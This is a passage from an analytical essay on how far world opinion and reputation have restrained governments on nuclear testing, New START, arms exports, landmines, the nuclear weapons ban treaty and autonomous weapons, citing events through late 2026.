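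A government can want esteem and still try to get it while giving up as little as possible, so her account doesn't refute Johnston's. It does weaken the case as evidence, since China's designers had probably finished testing the smaller warheads they needed for a new generation of missiles, and China has never ratified the treaty. The case is still the best evidence on testing for the standing view, because China gave up something of military value for little material reward. World opinion was strong enough to bring that about after China had conducted 45 tests, but there is no sign that it could have done so after 30.

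### India changes sides

India's government had done more than any other to turn world opinion against nuclear testing. According to Bunn, it argued in 1956 that nuclear tests violated international law and morality. In 1962 it helped persuade the UN General Assembly to condemn all such tests, and in 1964 it used that resolution to denounce China's first test as an affront to humanity.

In 1974 India itself exploded a device and called it peaceful, so that it would not count as a weapon test under the resolution. Four years later its prime minister, Morarji Desai, renounced peaceful explosions too, citing the developing conscience of the world. Bunn takes the 1974 excuse as evidence that a norm existed, since a government that didn't care would not have needed an excuse. That seems right, but it also shows that a government could satisfy the norm just by changing the label on a test.

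India turned against the CTBT in 1996. It had always wanted a test ban as a step towards general disarmament, and it now demanded that the nuclear powers commit to disarming within a fixed period, which they refused to do. It objected most strongly to a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect until 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. Pakistan had insisted that the list include every country with a nuclear capability. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the General Assembly that her country would never sign such an "unequal treaty". The phrase fits the explanation that concern for status drives defiance, since Asian nationalists had long used it for agreements that colonial powers imposed on weaker countries.

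India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India's government had changed less than two months before its tests, when the BJP took office after promising nuclear weapons in its manifesto. The new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to President Clinton that China and Pakistan had left India insecure, but both had worried Indian governments for decades and neither had suddenly become more dangerous that spring. In a poll taken straight after India's tests, about nine in ten city-dwellers approved.

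Foreign pressure probably backfired in one sense. The permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the clause naming India convinced many Indian strategists that they would soon lose the chance to test, and politicians could present testing as a refusal to accept second-class status. Public pressure for a treaty may therefore have brought the Indian tests forward, although the BJP and its predecessor had wanted a bomb since the 1960s. Private pressure, backed by the threat of sanctions, delayed the tests. In December 1995 an earlier government came close to testing but held back after American diplomats confronted it with satellite photographs of the preparations.

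After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions, Japan suspended aid, international lenders postponed loans and the Security Council condemned both countries. But the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it wanted help in South Asia after the attacks of 11 September. In 2008 it persuaded the countries that export nuclear technology to make an exception and let India buy reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Within ten years of defying world opinion, India had better terms for nuclear trade than before its tests. Such forgiveness weakens Guzman's calculation, and a government thinking of testing could conclude that the penalties would not last. India has nevertheless kept the testing moratorium it announced after the 1998 tests.

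### The Senate's vote and the moratorium that survived it

The United States had led the negotiations for the CTBT, and Clinton was the first leader to sign it. For two years the leading Senate Republicans, Trent Lott and Jesse Helms, kept it from a vote. Bunn reports that Lott called the treaty unverifiable and "overtaken by events" after the Indian and Pakistani tests. Lott then allowed a vote at short notice, once it was clear the treaty would fail.

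Days before the vote, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany published a joint appeal in *The New York Times*, and polls showed that around four in five Americans supported the treaty. Clinton asked for a postponement when he saw that he would lose. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. Ratification needed 67 votes.

Opponents said that monitors would miss small explosions and that American warheads might deteriorate without tests. Many also disliked Clinton, whom the House had impeached the previous December. Allied governments and most voters wanted ratification, but it failed. According to Dai's theory, international pressure works through voters, so it depends on people who will punish a politician over the issue. Hardly any senator expected to lose a seat over nuclear testing. The allies expressed dismay but kept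 cooperating with the United States.

The 1992 law had prohibited American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, so the Indian explosions ended the legal ban, and the Senate then declined to replace it. Even so, the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

One reason the United States has refrained from nuclear testing is that testing would help its rivals more. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that other countries would respond to an American test with their own and use them to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States already has data from more than a thousand explosions and an expensive programme for simulating new ones. Even a purely selfish government in that position should prefer that nobody tests, so its long restraint is weak evidence that world opinion prevents testing.

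North Korea, the only country known to have tested since 1998, had no such data. It conducted six tests between 2006 and 2017 despite condemnation and increasingly severe United Nations sanctions. It could not have hoped to hide them, since *Unfinished Business* records that 20 monitoring stations picked up even the small first test, when the international network was only 60% complete.

### Threats and accusations since 2023

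*Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty is not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and only 35 have. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States.

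Russia has kept other parts of the arrangement. It promised not to test as long as the United States refrained (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). It also runs 32 of the 337 planned sites in the monitoring network and shares their data. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, praised its contribution in an interview with Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. Russia would not have kept paying for these stations if it only wanted to offend the West. But it gains from knowing whether others test, and its promise openly depends on American behaviour, so reciprocity explains its conduct at least as well as concern for its reputation.

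That promise came under strain in October 2025, when President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that nobody could tell whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests involved no nuclear explosions. President Putin nonetheless told his officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

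In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear tests and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese army had tried to hide the explosions because it knew they violated China's commitments. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, rejected the accusation and said China was keeping its moratorium on testing (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*).

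American officials said one Chinese test took place on 22 June 2020 and that China had used decoupling, setting off a bomb inside a large cavity to muffle the shock. Batool, in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, notes that the test-ban organization initially said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. In a fuller statement on 17 February, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), it said its stations had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion, and nobody could determine their cause from those data alone.

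Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but that would require both the United States and China to ratify it. The American government has been working on detection instead. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), published in October, describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to learn how a muffled nuclear test registers on sensors.

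International opinion has little effect in such a dispute. Unless outsiders can establish that a breach happened, they cannot agree to condemn it, and most will believe whichever government they already trusted. If China did test, it tried hard to hide the test, which suggests that it expected exposure to hurt. If it did not, its reputation is suffering some undeserved damage. Batool argues that the American government may be using the charge to push China into arms talks, to make an American test seem like a fair response, or both. The second possibility resembles the danger that Carnegie and Carson identified, that publicity about cheating makes others more willing to cheat.

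No government has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged the nuclear powers to respect their moratoria strictly, though he thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. He added that Russia would respond in proportion if another country tested.

### The end of New START

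World opinion has been even less successful at limiting the number of nuclear weapons than at limiting tests. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not let Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while NATO wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the limits anyway, and in September 2025 he offered to keep observing them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too.

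Trump turned down Russia's offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and said he wanted a new and better treaty. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said it had to include China, because the Chinese arsenal had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. China refused, saying its arsenal was still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and urged the American government to accept Russia's offer. Americans also seem to have wanted limits. A poll that January for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a campaign group, found support for them in both parties.

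For a few days it seemed the two governments might keep to the limits anyway. Despite its headline, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported only that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were close to an agreement, which still needed both presidents' approval. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he could hardly imagine an informal extension. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement and that the decision was still up to the president.

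Each government has nevertheless said that its restraint depends on the other's. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament in February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did. He had reason to think that the Americans were "in no hurry to abandon these limits", according to The Republic, an American newspaper. DiNanno said that the United States would expand its forces only if the president ordered it. Satellite images can't show how many warheads each missile carries, and the two governments no longer exchange data, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether either has quietly added warheads.

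If both have held back, self-interest is probably enough to explain it. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, gave the Senate an argument in February that does not depend on foreign opinion. She said a temporary arrangement would be useful because her country would otherwise face a Chinese build-up and a rapid Russian one at the same time.

Talks on a successor have not begun. By August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the American government as refusing dialogue under current conditions. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to negotiations, but his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said later that month that there was still no bilateral dialogue (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

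On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen for the three countries' first summit. Xi called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons, but according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, his government's position is that the United States and Russia must first cut their arsenals of more than 5,000 warheads each. After 80 minutes the leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

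Eurasia Review's opinion article *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* defends the meeting by arguing that the three governments had no channel at all in February. This overlooks the talks they have held with Britain and France since 2010. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that those talks have produced no tangible results on disarmament, and that the same five governments made a stronger statement in 2022, which mentioned the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The association campaigns for disarmament and was likely to be disappointed, but it is right that the wording has become weaker.

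It is hard to find visible harm to either government from letting the limits go, partly because New START expired on schedule. Trump broke no promise by declining to replace it, so other governments learned nothing new about whether the United States keeps its agreements. He may have lost some standing, but the allies who would mind most also depend on American protection. Russia's suspension in 2023 was closer to a breach, and the American government responded by withholding its own data. But Western governments had already imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia over Ukraine and had few penalties left to add.

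Governments without nuclear weapons also have less to bargain with than they had in 1995. At that time, they could refuse to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and the nuclear powers made concessions until the conference agreed to do so. They now have more chances to criticize the nuclear powers, because the 1995 conference also strengthened the treaty's review process and made its meetings more frequent, but a government that wants more warheads can endure the criticism without losing anything it needs.

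## Does concern for reputation lead governments to sign, to comply, or both?

A government that signs a nuclear test ban usually stops testing at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether concern for its standing made it sign, stop or both. With arms exports the two decisions are separate, because a government signs a set of export rules once, in public, and then decides on thousands of licences over many years, most of which nobody abroad hears about.

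### Why arms exporters accepted rules

For most of the Cold War, the big exporting countries treated arms sales as a national matter. In 1998 the European Union adopted a Code of Conduct against arming governments that abuse human rights, and ten years later it made the rules legally binding. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, extended similar rules beyond Europe. Under the treaty, an exporting country must assess whether its weapons could be used in serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and refuse the sale if the risk is "overriding". Exporting countries make this assessment themselves, and the treaty sets no penalty for a lenient one.

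In *Dangerous Trade* (2015), the main study of this change, Erickson argues that the exporting democracies accepted the rules to protect their reputation abroad, but improved their compliance only where an arms scandal threatened them at home. By "reputation" she means the esteem in which others hold a state.

Erickson drew on 67 interviews with officials, campaigners, arms companies and experts, mostly in Belgium, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. She described them in *Roundtable 9-14* (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017), a published exchange with reviewers. Officials expected the rules to reduce their countries' sales and influence, and doubted that they would prevent wars or abuses. They supported the rules anyway because they wanted to look responsible, and they often mentioned the praise other governments had won with the 1997 landmine treaty. They also didn't want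 to be grouped with the United States, which until 2009 was the only country to vote against the process that led to the Arms Trade Treaty.

This testimony is fairly believable, because an official trying to impress an interviewer would more naturally claim to have cared about the victims. But only five of the interviews were in the United States, the largest exporter, compared with 18 in Belgium. Erickson explains that three governments in Belgium have a say in arms exports, and that American officials were hard to reach.

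Britain was an exception because its change of position began with domestic politics. A scandal over British sales to Saddam Hussein's Iraq helped Labour campaign on an "ethical" foreign policy in 1997, and in office it pushed for the EU code. Officials elsewhere in Europe told Erickson they found it difficult to oppose rules Britain supported.

One of the reviewers, Joshua Busby, suggested more selfish motives. Exporters may have wanted to keep weapons from reaching their own enemies, as British arms had in Iraq, or to ensure that competitors faced the same limits. Erickson replied that the officials she met did not expect the rules to reduce violence abroad. This is a stronger reply to Busby's first suggestion than to his second, since officials who held that view could still want the rules to apply to competitors such as France.

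### What exporters sold afterwards

To see whether exports changed, Erickson examined 22 of the largest exporters from 1981 to 2010. She compared the importing countries' human rights records with the major weapons they received, such as tanks, and with whether they received any small arms. If the new rules had worked, the worst abusers should have received less over time. They seemed to get a smaller share of small arms in the mid-2000s, but even this pattern disappeared in her statistical tests.

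Her figures end before the Arms Trade Treaty began, though by then the EU code had been in place for 12 years. A government could also have turned down a few notorious customers and barely changed the totals. Erickson thinks something like this did happen. In her account, governments that fear a scandal look harder at the deals most likely to cause one and approve most of the others as before.

A scandal is likely when the public can find out what the government has sold and campaign groups are there to protest. Belgium allows a comparison because it handed control of export licences to its regions after a 2003 scandal over small arms for Nepal. Flanders, where campaign groups are strong, has been more careful than Wallonia, where they are weak, although both are bound by the same treaties. But Wallonia's regional government also owns FN Herstal, one of the world's best-known makers of machine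 guns, so it has more to lose from refusing a sale. The comparison therefore can't show whether Flanders is more careful because of its campaign groups or because it has fewer jobs at stake.

Erickson found that voters rarely punish a government over arms sales, so ministers seem to fear the embarrassment itself. Foreign ministries, which care most about the country's image, usually negotiate the rules, but licensing decisions also involve ministries closer to the armed forces and the arms industry.

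The treaty's record since 2014 is much what she would have expected. A Boston College profile of her mentions critics' complaints that France, Italy and Britain kept arming Egypt during its crackdown on dissent, and that Britain signed an arms deal with Saudi Arabia while Saudi forces were attacking Yemen.

The murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018 was a good test of the theory. Germany, which Erickson had described as more sensitive to arms scandals than France, halted exports to Saudi Arabia within weeks. President Macron dismissed calls for a French halt as demagoguery. Both countries were parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, so membership does not explain the difference. But France also sold Saudi Arabia far more arms, and Germany's restraint did not last. In January 2024 its government dropped its objection to selling the Saudis Eurofighter jets.

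Even when governments accept rules for the sake of appearances, campaigners at home can use them. In 2019 a British campaign group persuaded the Court of Appeal that ministers had broken the country's arms export rules, which followed the EU's, by not assessing whether past Saudi air strikes in Yemen had violated the laws of war. Ministers stopped issuing new licences for weapons that might be used there. A year later they decided that any violations had been isolated incidents and resumed issuing licences.

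Some governments have been able to sign or join the Arms Trade Treaty without giving up much. The United States signed in 2013, but the Senate never approved the treaty, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. China joined the following year and could present itself as the more responsible power. A United Nations investigator later traced $267 million of arms and related supplies from China to Myanmar's military in the two years after its 2021 coup.

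### How the landmine ban made a weapon shameful

Landmines are a harder test because a government that honours the ban gives up one of its own weapons. Under the 1996 mine protocol, which China later accepted, an army could still keep antipersonnel mines without harming its reputation, as long as the mines were detectable and most of them destroyed themselves.

Campaigners wanted a ban on antipersonnel mines with no exceptions. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign one. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he and his allies avoided the UN's disarmament talks, where any government could block a decision. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty under which members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Members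 have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

A simple ban makes it easier to stigmatize a weapon. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) uses a description of stigma from the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan. People label a trait, attach an unpleasant stereotype to it, separate "them" from "us", and then treat "them" as inferior. The landmine campaign followed roughly this sequence. It stopped distinguishing between good and bad mines, made people associate all mines with maimed children, and ended with a public list of the countries that had renounced them, which grouped any government missing from it with Russia, China and Myanmar.

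Compliance has been high. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Most members therefore had something to give up, so a selection effect can't fully explain their compliance. It may explain much of it, though, since an army that expected no invasion could give up old mines willingly.

### American restraint without a signature

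The United States never signed the Mine Ban Treaty. President Clinton wanted an exception for the Korean border, and the negotiators refused. The United States nevertheless came close to doing what the treaty requires. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and, according to Just Security, has made none since 1997, although it still had just over three million in 2014. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* notes that US forces operated without them for nearly 30 years. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty had changed the behaviour of even powerful states that had not joined it.

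American officials were embarrassed about the Mine Ban Treaty. In November 2009 a State Department spokesman said that the Obama administration had reviewed its policy and would not join. Campaigners, foreign governments and members of Congress protested. A week later, according to a campaign press release carried by Common Dreams (2009), an American delegation told the treaty's review conference that the policy review was still going on.

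Official policy then changed with the party in the White House:

- In 2014 Obama ended production and purchases, and ruled out using the mines anywhere except Korea.
- In 2020 Trump let commanders use them in any part of the world, provided the mines destroyed themselves.
- In 2022 Biden restored most of Obama's limits and said he hoped to join the treaty eventually.
- In December 2025 Trump's administration removed them again.

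The United States loosened its policy on antipersonnel mines in 2020, but there is no sign that American commanders laid any in the two years when they were free to. The stigma may have restrained them, but they also had little use for mines. American troops were mostly hunting insurgents, and a minefield would have hindered their own movements. Most of their allies had joined the Mine Ban Treaty and could not legally have helped to lay one. The limit on what allies could do is an indirect effect of the treaty, but it has more to do with military convenience than with shame.

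Ukraine was a harder test, because by late 2024 Russian infantry were advancing on foot. Biden approved shipments of antipersonnel mines that November, less than two and a half years after ruling out such transfers. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Ukraine needed something to slow the Russians down (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*).

The latest reversal came in a memo from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself. The memo sets provisional rules and orders a permanent policy within 90 days. It describes mines as a "force multiplier" that helps outnumbered troops, removes all geographic limits on their use, and tells the services to stop destroying mines that still work. But it still forbids mines that stay active indefinitely and requires every American mine to destroy itself within 30 days, which it describes as stricter in some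 respects than international law requires. The American government is in effect trying to restore the older distinction between good and bad mines, which the campaign for the treaty had worked to abolish.

Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images suggesting that American aircraft scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but the system that drops them can also carry antipersonnel mines, and the campaign's latest annual report lists the United States as a possible user of those.

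### Five members leave

No government had left the landmine treaty until 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice within two months of one another that they would withdraw. Most of the dates below come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), and the Polish and Finnish plans come from The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

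| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Hundreds of millions of euros for new munitions |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Human Rights Watch lists none |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire mines |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Production of one million mines from 2028 |
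| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers |

All five gave much the same reason, the danger from Russia. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a state outside the treaty and had seen how that state was fighting in Ukraine. He promised Finland would not use mines in peacetime. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a report by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, gives most weight to what the Finns had learned about Russian tactics from the war. It also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy.

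In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area. It cited its security. Campaigners and other members protested, but nobody punished it. Less than two weeks later the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well, for the same reason. The ministers may have concluded from Lithuania's experience that the penalty for leaving was small, or they may have been reacting to Russia's war in Ukraine, as Lithuania had, and paid little attention to the precedent. Either way, leaving together meant that no single government had to take all the blame.

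The five governments drew plenty of criticism. Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 member states that expressed concern, as well as the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross, more than 100 Nobel laureates and 80,000 people who signed a petition. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, objected that a treaty about conduct in war is worth little if governments keep to it in peacetime and drop it when they feel threatened. In October 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton 2026), published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, warned of civilian casualties. But 22 states were only about 13% of the treaty's members at the time, and no ally is known to have withdrawn anything of value from the five.

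The clearest practical consequence of Finland's withdrawal is military. Finland and Sweden plan to defend themselves together, but Sweden is still a member of the treaty and interprets it strictly. FOI expects this to be a particular problem for their cooperation and says the allies will have to solve it quickly. The problem comes from Sweden's legal obligations and would be the same even if Finland's reputation in Sweden were undamaged.

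The withdrawals could have happened even if the stigma had not weakened. If mines were worth 100 units to a country during an invasion and nothing otherwise, and leaving the treaty brought 2 units of condemnation, the government should leave once it thought an invasion was more than 2% likely. A government that put the chance at 1% in 2012 and 5% after 2022 would join and later leave, even if it expected the same condemnation throughout. Keeping it in the treaty would have taken at least two and a half times as much condemnation.

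Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so the border is not the only factor. Norway needs mines less than Finland does, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300. It would also be more embarrassed to have them, because it hosted the talks that produced the treaty's text.

The treaty's exit rule may have led the others to leave sooner. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country at war at that point remains a member until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from leaving just when the ban mattered most. But the rule means that a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace, perhaps years earlier than it otherwise would. Because the five left lawfully, their reputation for keeping agreements should be almost intact, though they may have lost some standing.

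### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine had no such choice, because it was already at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until the fighting ended. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members have formally objected. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's massive use of mines gives the aggressor an advantage. But Russia never joined the treaty, so its use of mines is not a breach that could release Ukraine from its obligations.

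Ukraine has since made and used new antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones and others that drones can drop. This is the most serious breach by any member, and Ukraine's government depends heavily on the goodwill of the treaty's supporters in Europe. Those supporters have kept funding it. The National reports that Ukraine received 28% of the world's funding for mine clearance and related work in 2025, a larger share than any other country it mentions. Few donors would want to punish an invaded country by withholding money for mine clearance.

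Ukraine publicly gave a legal-sounding reason for breaking the Mine Ban Treaty when it could have broken it quietly, much as India once called a nuclear test peaceful. Friendly governments rejected the reason, but the decision to give one suggests that Ukraine still cares about seeming to respect the rules. Governments are also still joining the treaty. Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined under less military pressure, bringing the membership to 162 after five other countries left.

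### A ban that no nuclear power has joined

Campaigners against nuclear weapons tried to repeat the Ottawa method. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear powers stayed away from the talks. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against the treaty. It had attended because its parliament insisted.

The treaty's supporters did not expect the nuclear powers to sign. They hoped that a ban would make the weapons shameful and so start a debate inside those countries. Sauer and Reveraert explain that this is difficult because a stigma works on people who share the beliefs behind it, and nuclear-armed governments see their weapons as a sign of status. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In 2015 Boris Johnson, then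 mayor of London, warned that without its nuclear submarines Britain would become "a kind of military capon". He was plainly worried about Britain's standing, but he thought disarming would damage it.

No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or given up a warhead because of it. It has had more effect on investors. In January 2018 ABP, the large Dutch pension fund for public employees, said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. Norway's state oil fund had been excluding such companies since the 2000s, so the treaty did not start the practice. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several European fund managers relaxed their limits on arms makers.

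Attendance by American allies followed a similar course. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the members' first meeting in 2022, despite American disapproval. Observing creates no obligations, so it was an easy way to please voters who dislike nuclear weapons. Three of the four returned in 2023, but no NATO country attended in March 2025.

Of the 122 countries that voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, only a little over 70 had joined it by 2025. Sweden voted for it, but the American defence secretary reportedly warned that signing would endanger military cooperation, and in 2019 the Swedish government decided not to sign. Sweden joined NATO five years later. About a hundred governments approved of the ban, but Sweden needed the support of the United States, which opposed it.

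### Signing once and honouring repeatedly

Concern for reputation works well at getting governments to sign treaties, because signing is a single public act and governments can see who else has done it. Erickson's interviews are good evidence that it led arms exporters to sign up to arms trade rules against their material interests. It works less well for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, because the governments that matter most feel no shame at staying out.

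How well governments honour a treaty seems to depend partly on how often they have to decide whether to comply. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, officials face the temptation to break the rules with every export licence, usually unobserved. Under the landmine treaty, the main sacrifice comes once, when the army destroys its stockpile, and rebuilding one is slow. Finland announced its decision to leave in April 2025 and does not expect to start making mines until 2028. Until a government has new mines it can't lay any, whatever it thinks of foreign opinion, so the treaty's excellent record is due partly to a lack of mines and not only to concern for reputation.

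The United States, by contrast, kept to most of the landmine ban for decades without signing it. A government can avoid disgrace through its conduct alone, and may later find that conduct easier to change than a treaty commitment. Restraint failed both with and without a signature when Russian troops were advancing or seemed likely to. In 2024 the United States supplied mines to Ukraine, which had signed the ban, with little practical difficulty.

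## Has majority opinion moved the military powers on autonomous weapons?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have modeled their effort on the landmine campaign, which succeeded against an old weapon that many armies thought they could do without. But the armies they hope to restrain are still building autonomous weapons and expect to need them.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a human making either decision. Once activated, it searches for anything that matches a stored description of a target. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

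Outsiders can't easily tell how much armies already use autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, while campaigners say that armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. A drone looks much the same from the ground whether or not a person approved its attack, so a government accused of leaving the decision to a machine could often deny it. That would make a promise to keep humans in control hard to enforce through reputational pressure.

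Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Even so, a 1995 protocol to the treaty prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out. But no major army had built its plans around blinding lasers, so governments gave up little by agreeing.

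### Four years of votes

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organizations, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restricts the rest. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW's members responded the next month by giving a group of government experts until 2026 to work on the subject, but no mandate to negotiate. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots suspected that the long timetable was meant to keep the issue out of the UN General Assembly, where no government has a veto.

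The General Assembly took up autonomous weapons anyway. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on a resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on it again in December. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voted against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
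| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution, with 163 states in favour by the ICRC's count. The majority has not grown since 2023, when 164 states voted in favour, but it had little room to grow because the UN has only 193 member states.

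The resolutions became more demanding. The first asked Guterres for a report, and the second arranged informal consultations in New York. The third called on the CCW's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The ICRC describes the fourth as a call to negotiate. The sponsors kept about 160 votes while asking for more, which is an achievement, but they had also kept the earlier texts mild. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) says that the 2024 resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them.

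The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons, then joined Russia in voting against the 2025 one. It also opposed a separate 2025 resolution that did little more than arrange informal exchanges about military AI. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* links the change in American voting to the return of President Trump. Foreign opinion barely changed between the 2024 and 2025 votes, and it did not stop a new president from reversing his predecessor's position.

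Other shifts were smaller. India voted against the resolution in 2023, but in the full Assembly in 2025 it neither voted against it nor abstained. China and Poland, which was then leaving the landmine treaty, both abstained in 2025.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The experts agreed on a text in September 2026 without deciding whether it should be legally binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, as saying that 128 states had reached consensus. But the text had become weaker during the talks. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

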